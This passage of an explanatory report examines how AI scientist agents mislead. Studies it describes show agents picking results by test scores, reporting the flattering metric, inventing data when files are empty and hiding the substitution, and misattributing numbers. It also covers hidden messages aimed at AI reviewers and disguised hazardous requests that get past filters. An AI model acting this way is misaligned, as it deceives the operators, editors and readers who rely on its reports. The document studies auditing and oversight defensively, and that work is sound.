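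In seven of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory reported poor results, with accuracies between 49% and 54%, little or no better than tossing a coin.

### Choosing the measure of success

Researchers can also mislead by calculating several measures and reporting the best one. The third test used two measures that were equally reasonable by design. Shape-weighted accuracy is

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_i \cdot \mathbb{1}(y_i = \hat{y}_i)}{\sum_i C_i}$$

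where $C_i$ is the number of different shapes in row $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise, so rows with a greater variety of shapes count for more. Colour-weighted accuracy is the same formula with colours in place of shapes.

Luo and colleagues then mislabelled 30% of the most varied rows in the test set, by shape in some runs and by colour in others, which pushed one measure below the other. With a simple reference method, the gap was about three points in the shape runs and five in the colour runs. A system that reported selectively would leave out the lower of the two measures.

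Agent Laboratory reported only shape-weighted accuracy in all 20 runs where the instructions listed that measure first, including the ten where it was the less flattering one. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, it reported both measures in 17 runs and only shape-weighted accuracy in the other three. Shape-weighted accuracy was the more flattering measure in those three, but three runs are too few to establish a pattern. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 40% to 70% of runs, depending on the setting. In most of the rest it reported neither and gave something else, such as its training loss or a measure it had devised. The testers found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system. The choices look arbitrary, but they still make it harder for an operator who asked for both measures to compare projects.

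### Choosing the result after the fact

The clearest failures came in the fourth test. Both systems try several versions of an experiment, and a language model with access to the test scores then picks the one to develop or report.

Luo and colleagues chose five candidate experiments from each of 20 research projects, so that the candidates ranked in the same order on test scores as on training and validation scores. They recorded which candidate each system selected. Then they reversed the test scores, giving the best candidate the worst test score and the worst candidate the best, and changed nothing else. A system that selected only on training and validation results would make the same choices as before. Each condition had 200 trials.

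| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate under the original scores, but chose it about half the time when that candidate had the highest test score. Agent Laboratory also chose the worst candidate more often, but the increase was smaller.

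Some reluctance to report a candidate with good training results and a poor test score is sensible, because that pattern often means the method has memorised its training data. But this doesn't justify choosing a candidate that did badly in training and validation and very well on the test, a result that would make a careful researcher suspect a bug. Whatever the reason for the choice, a test score that helped to decide it is no longer a fair estimate of performance on new data.

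A worked example shows how much luck alone can add. Suppose a system tries 20 methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 1,000 examples with independent errors. The standard error of one measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145$$

or about 1.45 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the best method is therefore

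$$0.70 + 1.87 \times 0.0145 \approx 0.727$$

A paper that reports only the best of 20 methods will give a score of about 72.7% for a method that gets 70% on new examples. A reader who thought the system had tested only one method would put the chance of a score that high at about 3%, and might well accept it as a real improvement over 70%. With 20 methods, the chance that at least one scores that high is about one half.

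This bonus grows with the number of candidates. The best of five would score about 71.7%, and the best of 100 would score about 73.6%. A larger test set shrinks the bonus, and with 10,000 examples it would be less than one point for 20 methods. It also shrinks if the methods tend to fail on the same examples, as similar methods usually do. A system can remove the bonus by choosing a method on the validation set and testing only that one.

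Newer agents have done the same thing in much more realistic research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents had run many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators corrected for this selection.

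### When the data do not exist

Luo and colleagues always supplied usable data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, May 2026) tests what happens when an agent lacks something it needs. Its 33 tasks, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct, cover fields from oceanography to archaeology. Each task is meant to have only one correct response, which is to admit that it can't be done as set. That description fits a task with an empty data file better than some of the others, such as choosing four benchmarks from 20, which can be done honestly.

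Each agent was simply a language model with tools for running code, handling files and writing a report. Seven models attempted every task once, for a total of 231 runs. The researchers checked the reports and traces against checklists they had written beforehand. They labelled 36 runs (15.6%) "Fail", meaning clear misconduct. The headline figure of 34.2% also includes runs labelled "Flawed", where the work was poor but not dishonest, so it is not a rate of misconduct.

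Of 33 tasks, Claude 4.6 Sonnet failed one, GPT 5.2 two, DeepSeek V3.2 three, Gemini 3.1 Pro five, Qwen3.5 six, GLM 5 Pro seven and Kimi 2.5 Pro 12.

The models failed most often when data was missing or a tool was unavailable, with seven failures in 21 runs for each problem. In one task, the file of sensor readings contained nine column headings and no rows. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave precise vibration and temperature figures, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not appear in the file. In another task, Kimi had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. The gaps in the notebook were marked, but Kimi filled them with a centrifuge speed, a solvent and other details that it attributed to the literature. A wrong value in such a procedure could injure someone who follows it.

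#### What the instructions demanded

The instructions help to explain these results. They told the agents that nobody would answer questions, and they strictly forbade stopping because of errors, missing data or uncertainty. An agent that did the honest thing and stopped was therefore disobeying an order. The agents had a command for quitting, but its description labeled quitting a project failure.

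Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the order to finish by repeating the three missing-data tasks with and without it. Each of the seven models did each task three times, for 63 runs per condition. The order barely changed how often the agents made synthetic data, which they did in 36 runs with it and 35 without. But it made them much more likely to hide the substitution, which they did in 13 runs with the order (20.6%) and two without it (3.2%).

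Disclosing a problem often did little to fix the report. Some agents mentioned the problem in a limitations section but left the main tables and recommendations unchanged, so a manager who read only the recommendations would not have learned about it.

Some of the paper's claims go further than its data. According to the abstract, all seven models generated synthetic data across the missing-data tasks, but in the repeated runs GPT-5.2 never did so in 18 attempts. In one of the three tasks, which included a real week of electricity readings, no model invented data under pressure. The researchers also did all the labelling and did not measure how often they agreed with each other. Each category has only three tasks, so the ranking of models within any one category means very little.

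### Real numbers in the wrong place

Invented data may not be the most common reason why a number in an AI-written paper is wrong. The best evidence comes from a benchmark with no known scientific answers. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists for unpublished follow-up projects to 15 papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents attempted every project. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the rules of conduct, including one that every reported number must trace back to a log.

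The projects' results weren't known in advance, but the agents' files showed what work they had done, so a judge could check each paper against those files. The judge was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, that was also one of the nine agents. It gave 114 of the 135 papers a failing grade on integrity. Lee and colleagues attribute most of these failures to claims of work never done, mismatches between paper and code, and numbers that don't match the records.

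In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed all 540 judgments (four for each paper) criterion by criterion. Checks on whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, and checks on whether numbers could be traced failed 38% of the time. Checks for hard-coded results, where the program contains the desired answer, failed only 1% of the time. The typical mismatch was fairly small. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the log showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions where the agent had run nine.

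Annotators then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, not results. The annotators traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. The other 53 were unsupported. Of these, 47 (89%) existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six appeared nowhere in the files. When the sample is weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, the 89% falls to 81%.

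One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but the only match in the files was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Other mistakes are more damaging, such as a fidelity of 0.9992 that the paper credited to its new method when it belonged to the method the new one was meant to improve on. Searching the files for these numbers would not expose either error, because both numbers appear there.

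Of the 211 numbers sampled, 53 were unsupported, but this share is not the error rate because the sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already confirmed. After correction for this, roughly a quarter to a third of the reported results lacked the right source. The six missing numbers don't prove fabrication, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or quoted it from an earlier paper. Both annotators belonged to the research team, but they agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they labelled separately.

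### Whether newer models do better

The best recent models do better, though progress is uneven. In *Into the Unknown*, 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity check, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the papers by the other six agents passed. GPT-6 Astra never failed a check on whether the paper matched the code, while those six agents failed between 56% and 84% of these checks.

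Newer versions do not always score better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 65% of the individual integrity criteria, Claude Opus 5 about 60% and Claude Opus 5.5 about 90%. Longer runs scored worse overall, but the link disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for differences between agents and projects.

The strict pass mark makes the gap between agents look larger than it is. An average paper faced about 18 integrity criteria and failed if it missed one. An agent that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently, would have only about 15% of its papers pass. The choice of judge also matters. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers under a slightly different set-up, it passed 12, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents as the cleanest group, so the ranking is probably not just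 due to GPT-6 Astra favouring other OpenAI models.

Claude Opus 5.5's results show why the pass rate alone is not enough. The judge checked only two or three number-related criteria in each paper, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually met them. But the automatic checker could confirm only 14% of the numbers it reported, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. The checker misses many correct numbers, so 14% is a minimum, though the checker missed them at about the same rate for different agents. Claude Opus 5.5 may get its headline results right and be much less accurate with the rest.

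Even for GPT-6 Astra, four failures in 15 papers are compatible with a true failure rate of about 8% to 55%. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions for integrity, completeness and scientific merit.

Comparisons with the systems from 2025 are harder. One task in SciIntegrity-Bench closely copies the 20 coded datasets of Luo and colleagues. The newer models failed only one of 21 runs on benchmark choice and none on peeking at test data or picking favourable measures. But the older systems had not peeked either, and a single run per task can't reveal a bias that showed up only over hundreds of choices. None of the 11 categories repeats the swapped-score experiment, where the older systems did worst. The selection in InnovationEval suggests that this problem persists in newer systems.

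### What an artificial task leaves out

A controlled test measures what a system does in a particular situation, but not how often that situation comes up in ordinary research. Suppose one real project in 50 runs into an empty data file, and an agent commits misconduct in a third of those cases. The misconduct would then affect fewer than 1% of projects, although the test result is 33%. It could affect many more in a field where instruments often break down. An operator who wants a figure for the risk report has to count how often these situations occur in its own work.

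The artificial set-up can also remove information that a researcher would normally use. The five-letter codes gave no scientific reason to choose one dataset over another. In a real project, a system would have information about what each dataset contained and which ones were standard in its field, and it might choose better or just choose what was popular. Luo and colleagues caution against extending their findings beyond the two systems or beyond machine learning.

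An experiment in late 2026 came closer to ordinary research. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies between 19 August and 12 November and shared them on the preprint platform alphaXiv. People set the broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose their own hypotheses and methods. In a blind comparison of 202 of these studies with human preprints, two AI judges scored how well the claims matched the evidence. The agents' studies scored 9.32 out of 10, and the human preprints scored 7.23.

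Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* gives a more mixed account. In some of their shared forums, agents commonly retracted mistaken claims before publication and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. But the researchers also found that when evaluation relied on the text alone, agents frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in their code. Running the code exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when reading the papers, so the AI judges' high marks are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody had planted known errors in the 936 studies, so the number that went unnoticed is unknown. A controlled test can measure this.

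### Misleading without an aim to deceive

Shah presented the results on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 at a research integrity conference in May 2026. The notice in Library Learning Space (2026) reported that both systems had made up data and engaged in "p-hacking", which means repeating an experiment and reporting only the best outcome. That description of the effect is accurate, but words like "misconduct" and "fabrication" suggest a motive, and the experiments give a fairly ordinary explanation of the cause. The builders of these systems let the selecting model see the test scores, and it tended to choose the candidate with the best-looking numbers. This biases the paper whether or not anything in the system represents the idea of misleading someone.

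An agent can make a false claim by copying a value from the wrong row of a results file, a mistake that tired human researchers also make. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regard this as a record-keeping failure and recommend that agents insert numbers directly from the result files instead of retyping them.

Other cases are harder to excuse. The InnovationEval transcripts show that the agents knew about the selection they failed to disclose properly. In a SciIntegrity-Bench task on advertising, the company set its advertising budget from earlier sales, which made the relationship between the two circular. Gemini noted a possible way to deal with this in a code comment, then used a simpler method and claimed a return on advertising of about 1,099%. These traces show that the relevant information was available when the system wrote its report. They don't establish that it intended to deceive anyone,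 and Yang and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they describe agents as actively constructing evidence to hide a gap. The drop in hidden fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2% suggests that the instructions, which people wrote, were at least partly responsible for the fabrication.

A risk report should describe the effect of a false result first, because the effect determines how much harm the result can do. The builder doesn't need to settle the question of motive to record what the paper claimed, what the files show and whether a reader would have been misled. The cause belongs in a separate entry because it determines the fix. The builder can hide test scores from the model that selects results, and can give an agent permission to stop when data are missing. If an agent still conceals invented data after these changes, as happened in two of the 63 runs without pressure, the builder has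 a stronger reason to suspect the model itself.

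## Checking a claim against traces, code and data

An editor who receives an ordinary paper from an AI scientist must trace its claims back to the files behind them, because there is no known answer or planted error to check against.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Adding our correction to Graph WaveNet cuts the average forecasting error from 1.588 to 1.556." Graph WaveNet is an established model for predicting road traffic. The figures come from a project by XCientist, a research system built mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the project and a way of auditing it.

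The auditor first splits the sentence into everything that has to be true: the system ran both models, it got these two numbers, the new model is the old one with something added, and the addition caused the improvement.

Next, the auditor looks for the log entry, settings and code version of the experiment that produced 1.556. Another passage in the paper that repeats the number doesn't count as support. If the auditor can't find the experiment, the claim is unverifiable, which doesn't mean it is false.

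After finding the experiment, the auditor compares its code with the description. An early version in the XCientist project replaced Graph WaveNet with a different model instead of adding to it, and the replacement performed worse. If it had performed better, a claim that an addition improved Graph WaveNet would still have been false, even if both reported scores were correct. The auditor also needs evidence that the code ran, because a project folder can contain finished code that the system never executed.

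Then come the numbers. The auditor checks which dataset, measure and model version 1.556 goes with, and recalculates any average from the individual results.

Checking a claim that an addition caused an improvement requires an ablation, a run with the addition switched off. XCientist has to build such a switch for every component. In the traffic project, switching off one filter changed the error by only 0.0019, so XCientist replaced the filter. In another project, on memory for language models, some of these ablations were missing, so Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to the whole system rather than to any single part.

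Finally, the auditor lists every experiment in the trace and counts those that the paper leaves out. The number can be large. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tried 190 model configurations while learning to identify nearby galaxies. With that many attempts, the best score would be partly due to luck, so the team retrained two of the best models and tested them on a separately built sample. About 27% of the galaxies in the new test set were also in the original research data, but removing them did not change the models' ranking. An auditor who saw only the final score would not have known to ask about the number of attempts or the overlap in the data.

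### What traces and code add

Luo and colleagues measured how much access to traces and code helps an auditor detect failures. For each of the four failures in their controlled tests, they assembled 200 research projects, half with the failure and half without. They then gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a description of the failure and had it judge whether the failure was present. In one condition the model received only the paper, and in the other it also received the traces and code.

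| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with traces and code | Flawed projects caught, with traces and code | Sound projects flagged, with traces and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Choice of result | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

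Luo and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged projects that are flawed. Recall, $R$, is the share of flawed projects that the auditor flags.

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. It was 0.48 with the paper alone and 0.75 with traces and code. Reading only the paper was no better than guessing, since an auditor that flagged every project would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

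The gain from the extra files is large, but the test may overstate it. Some failures were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To create leaked test data, for example, they changed the code and then edited the logs to match. The papers from those projects may have contained no sign of the failure, while the logs were complete by design, and real logs can have gaps. The experiment also gave auditors the traces and code together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

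### Why most flagged papers may be sound

Half of the projects in that test were flawed. If a journal receives a much smaller share of flawed papers, the same auditor will produce mostly false alarms.

As an illustration, suppose that 10% of 1,000 submitted papers are flawed, and that the auditor catches 80% of the flawed papers but also flags 30% of the sound ones. These rates are close to the overall ones that Luo and colleagues measured, but the 10% is only an assumption. The auditor flags 80 of the 100 flawed papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones. The share of flagged papers that are flawed is

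$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.08}{0.35} \approx 0.23$$

Fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers are actually flawed. If half of all submissions were flawed, that share would rise to 73%, so the value of a flag depends heavily on how many of the journal's submissions are flawed.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the remaining flawed papers. An auditor that caught every flawed paper but still flagged 30% of sound ones would raise the share of flagged papers that are actually flawed to only 27%. If it still caught 80% of flawed papers but flagged just 5% of sound ones, that share would be 64%.

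Of the 650 papers without a flag, only 20 (about 3%) are flawed. An editor could reasonably use such an auditor to decide which papers need a closer look, but should not reject a paper because of a flag alone.

### When the record is missing

Luo and colleagues' auditor had to answer yes or no, but in practice an auditor often can't tell because the system didn't keep the necessary file. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens.

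Wang and colleagues use the term "claim drift" for an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the source, code or experiment behind it. A change of design halfway through does not count as drift if the system corrects the paper to match. They audited XCientist and three other systems on three computing tasks, checking the links from the cited literature to the idea, from the idea to the code that ran, and from the experiment to the conclusion. For each link that a claim depended on, a language model labelled the claim as supported, drifted or unverifiable. A stronger model with web access then re-examined every record labelled unverifiable.

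| System | Records checked | Drifted | Unverifiable | Unverifiable, later supported | Unverifiable, later drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCientist | 362 | 3 | 26 | 22 | 1 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 28 | 16 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 39 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 46 | 10 |

The headline measure, the "audit claim drift rate", is the share of checked claims that either drifted or were unverifiable. It ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% for XCientist, depending on the task and the link. For EvoScientist it reached 88.9% in two cases, but in each, eight of the nine claims were unverifiable and none had drifted. The measure's name is misleading here, because it suggests that EvoScientist misdescribed nearly all of its work.

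On a second look, 135 of the 198 unverifiable records turned out to be supported, 35 (about one in six) had drifted, and 28 remained unresolved. Because most unverifiable records did not turn out to be mismatches, a risk report should count the two separately and say how hard the auditors searched before giving up.

People also reviewed 20 selected records and kept 14 of the model's automatic labels. They changed five records from unverifiable to supported after recovering missing files, and one from drifted to supported after clarifying its scope.

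XCientist's advantage is probably real, since it was built to keep these records, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. XCientist's developers did the audit, and they had extra documents linking its ideas to its experiments. Each system was also judged on its own claims, which differed in number and kind.

### How the form of the trace matters

Even a complete trace is of little use if the auditor can't find the relevant part. Queen and colleagues tested this with three systems that had all worked on classifying stars whose brightness varies. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 to make the work look better, for example by inflating a result or deleting a stated limitation. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

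The three traces were organised differently. DiscoveryAgent, the researchers' own system, divides its work into rounds that each test one hypothesis, and it saves a checkpoint after every query in a round. Each checkpoint contains the agents' conversations and results, with a readable summary saved beside it. A version history tracks the code. The trace from Kosmos, another AI scientist, consisted of 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and figures. The trace from a general coding agent was one large working folder.

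The auditor achieved an F1 of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's trace and scored lower on the other two. In the Kosmos report, the researchers changed the coverage of one type of measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the relevant summary pointed to another file that held the true value. In the coding agent's report, the researchers deleted a warning that the system had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion. The evidence was in the folder, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

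When the auditor saw only the reports, its F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. The scoring exaggerates this fall somewhat because it counted "uncertain" as a miss, although that is often the right answer when there is no evidence to consult. The comparison between systems is also imperfect, because their reports contained different claims, some harder to check than others. DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, as rated by other language models.

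In a small study, eight human reviewers each had an hour to find errors in a paper in which the researchers had planted 36. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, a language model that could search all the files and answer questions about them. The second group found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the first. But the first group was forbidden to use any AI tools, so the difference may come from having an AI assistant rather than from DiscoveryAgent's records. Even with the audit agent, people found only about a tenth of the planted errors. Nineteen of the second group's 33 findings matched no planted error, and the study does not establish how many of those were real faults.

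The audit agents were also useful outside the experiment. One traced a suspicious set of predictions to a download of forbidden test data and identified the round when it happened. The team went back to the checkpoint before that round, blocked the source and repeated the later work. In a genetics project, an audit found that DiscoveryAgent had treated genes as members of one family because their names began with the same letters, which made the groups biologically meaningless. Checking that the paper matched the code would not have been enough to catch this error, because the code itself grouped the genes incorrectly.

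### Where a machine can check the proof

Mathematics allows a stricter check. A mathematician or a language model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody needs the trace to know whether the proof is valid. A valid proof also stays valid however many attempts failed before it, whereas an experimental result is much less trustworthy if it was picked from a thousand attempts.

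On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which provided a very large test case. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

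The rest depended on ordinary checking, and problems appeared immediately. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites the website Retraction Watch. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The company says its own audit found the problems. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

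Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but they are only the early corrections. The error rate won't be known until mathematicians have checked the whole collection. Mint still described the papers as subject to independent scrutiny, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

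A person still has to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the theorem in the manuscript, with no extra assumption that makes it easier to prove. This is again a comparison of code with its description, but on a much shorter text. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important, and it doesn't help much with a badly written explanation. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article in The Conversation whose author had a senior colleague try to read one manuscript on a problem he knew well. The colleague found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a referee.

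The author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the famous results, and it called the work a serious hallucination. That is poor evidence against the proof, because a language model's assessment of a manuscript is far less reliable than a completed Lean check. Outside mathematics there is usually no equivalent of Lean. For example, a computer can verify that a calculation follows from a table of sensor readings, but it can't verify that anyone took the readings.

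### Should journals require full traces?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete traces and code with every paper by an AI scientist. Their experiment supports giving auditors more than the paper, but requiring complete traces and code in every case is harder to defend.

The obvious difficulty is the volume of material. Queen and colleagues describe tens of thousands of lines of generated code, and logs and code that can run to millions of lines. No volunteer referee will read that, so in practice the rule would require an AI auditor and people to investigate its flags. If each of the 350 flagged papers in the illustration took four hours to investigate, a journal would spend 1,400 hours to find 80 flawed papers, or 17.5 hours per flawed paper. Rerunning whole projects would be even more expensive. Queen and colleagues did not fully test the components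 of their own system because of the expense.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some failures never appear in the logs, so even a full trace may be incomplete. A more serious problem is that a trace covers only one run. An operator could run an AI scientist 20 times, choose the best paper and submit it with an accurate trace of that run. The journal would need a list of all the runs, and would have to trust the operator to make it complete. Usage records from the company that supplies the model would help the journal check the list.

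An operator can also edit a trace afterwards. Luo and colleagues did so openly when they planted failures in their test projects, and somebody else could use the same method to remove a failure. They also mention that people have hidden messages in papers to influence AI reviewers. Millions of lines of logs would offer many more places to hide messages meant to influence an AI auditor.

A trace may contain the system's own sensible explanation of why it chose one experiment over another, but that explanation is also language model output and may not describe what produced the choice. Auditors can treat it as a hypothesis to test. The experiment in which Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores is a good model because it showed what influenced the systems' choices without relying on their explanations. XCientist applies a similar rule to progress reports and does not count a stage as complete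 until a separate checker has inspected the files that stage was supposed to produce.

Companies will also resist full disclosure. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had urged developers to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind mathematical results. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power and the number of problems attempted. But it did not name the model or publish the prompts, and it released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. In some fields, a trace may also contain hazardous detail that a journal should not publish.

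A two-part rule seems more workable. Every paper would come with its code, data, raw results and a list of attempts, which are the files an auditor needs most often. The operator would keep the full trace in an archive and open it to the journal's auditors if a check raised a question.

### What to archive

The archive has to allow someone who was not involved to repeat the audit. For an AI scientist, a risk report should confirm that it contains the following:

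| Material | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The original instructions, and every later change or approval by a person | What the system had to do, and how much people helped |
| The name, version, settings and standing instructions of each model | Whether the report describes the system that did the work |
| The code as it stood at each experiment, including the source of any copied code | Whether the method in the paper is the one that ran |
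| The software environment, random seeds and computing budget | Whether a rerun gives the same result |
| The data or a permanent link to it, the division into training, validation and test sets, and a record of downloads | Whether the system substituted data or saw the test answers |
| Raw outputs and logs from every experiment, including crashes and discarded attempts | Where each number came from, and what the paper left out |
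| The candidates and scores available at each selection, and the choice made | Whether test results influenced the choice |
| All messages and tool calls, in order and with times | When an error entered the project, and what it affected |
| The passages behind each citation | Whether the source supports the sentence |
| A list of all runs on the project, including those that produced no paper | Whether the operator picked the best of many |

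An index file that links each result in the paper to its experiment, code version and output file would also save auditors a great deal of time. The audits of Kosmos and the coding agent failed largely because such links were missing. The AI scientist can write the index as it works, but the entries are themselves claims, so a person or a separate program should test a sample of them.

The archive should also be hard to alter. DiscoveryAgent's auditors normally have read-only access, so they can't change the record. To guard against changes by the operator, the system can calculate a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the file does, and send it to an outside archive during the run. If someone later edited a log, it would no longer match its checksum, and if someone deleted a failed experiment, its checksums would remain in the outside archive without matching files.

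## Screening dual-use research before and during a run

Dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, needs checks before and during the run. An archived trace helps people correct a paper afterward, but it can't undo a laboratory accident or take back dangerous instructions a system has already written.

In an ordinary laboratory, a committee approves the project and the researchers deal with hazards as they come up. A chemist who realises that the next step would give off a toxic gas looks for another route. An AI scientist may start from a harmless goal that a committee has approved, such as making a cheaper dye, and take the same step without anyone reading or approving it.

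Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, classify the risks of these systems in three ways:

- by the user's intent, which may be openly malicious, malicious but concealed, or harmless, in which case any harm is an unintended consequence;
- by scientific domain, which may be chemical, biological, radiological, mechanical, informational or an emerging technology;
- by effect, which may fall on the natural environment, on human health, or on society and the economy.

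The categories overlap. If a robot arm spills solvent during an honest project, the harm is unintended, the hazard is both mechanical and chemical, and the spill may affect staff and local water.

Intent matters most for screening because it determines where the warning signs appear. A filter on requests may stop somebody who openly asks for a weapon, but an unintended hazard doesn't appear in the request. It may lie in a by-product, and the damage may take years to show. The classification lists job losses alongside chemical weapons without rating severity or probability, so a risk report has to add both ratings.

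### Six places for a check

Checking the research goal takes the fewest resources because it can stop a project before it starts, but it covers only what the user writes. In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such a check as part of an AI scientist with safeguards at several stages. Their filter combines Llama Guard, a language model that detects harmful requests, with a second checker that labels each request "pass", "warning" (risky but still worth pursuing) or "reject". The system refuses a request if either one flags it.

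The researchers wrote 240 hazardous research tasks in six fields. The filter refused 208 of them (87%), while GPT-4o alone refused 65%. When the researchers disguised the requests, the filter's refusal rate ranged from 54% to 100%, depending on the disguise. A filter that refused every request would score 100% on these tests, and the researchers report no matching test on harmless requests, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

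Refusal isn't always the right response. In half of the 240 tasks, the research looks legitimate but might have bad side effects or involve a dangerous procedure. The filter accepted only 32 tasks, so it must have refused at least 88 of those 120. A hospital studying an infectious disease, for example, needs precautions, and refusing to help would end useful work.

The models inside an AI scientist may also refuse dangerous requests, but they do so less reliably in science than on more familiar subjects. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, tested 22 models and found that nearly all handled ordinary harmful content well but did much worse on scientific safety. Even standard research questions could lead models to reveal restricted expertise. They suggest that developers have trained longest against the older, better-known harms, and that many defences react more to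 forbidden words than to the user's intent. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 built for long reasoning was also more vulnerable than the standard version, which is worrying because research systems depend on long reasoning.

A hazardous step in an otherwise harmless project can first appear in the research plan. An expert who reads the plan can spot a toxic by-product or ask why the project needs a particular organism. But the system may change its plan after every round of experiments, and each new version needs its own check. In SafeScientist, a monitoring agent follows the other agents' discussion as they develop the research idea, and corrects them when it detects a problem. It is unclear how well this works, because every value in the table meant to show its effect is a placeholder, according to the caption.

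An operator can withhold some tools and databases altogether. This works even when the model behaves badly, although it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The operator can also have a monitor check each tool call as the system makes it. Zhu and colleagues tried this on 120 tasks with simulated instruments. With a well-meaning user, the monitor raised the share of calls that followed the safety rules from 43.3% to 50%, a gain small enough that it could be luck. The improvement was much clearer when an agent was pushing the system towards dangerous practices, with the share rising from 5.8% to 47.5%.

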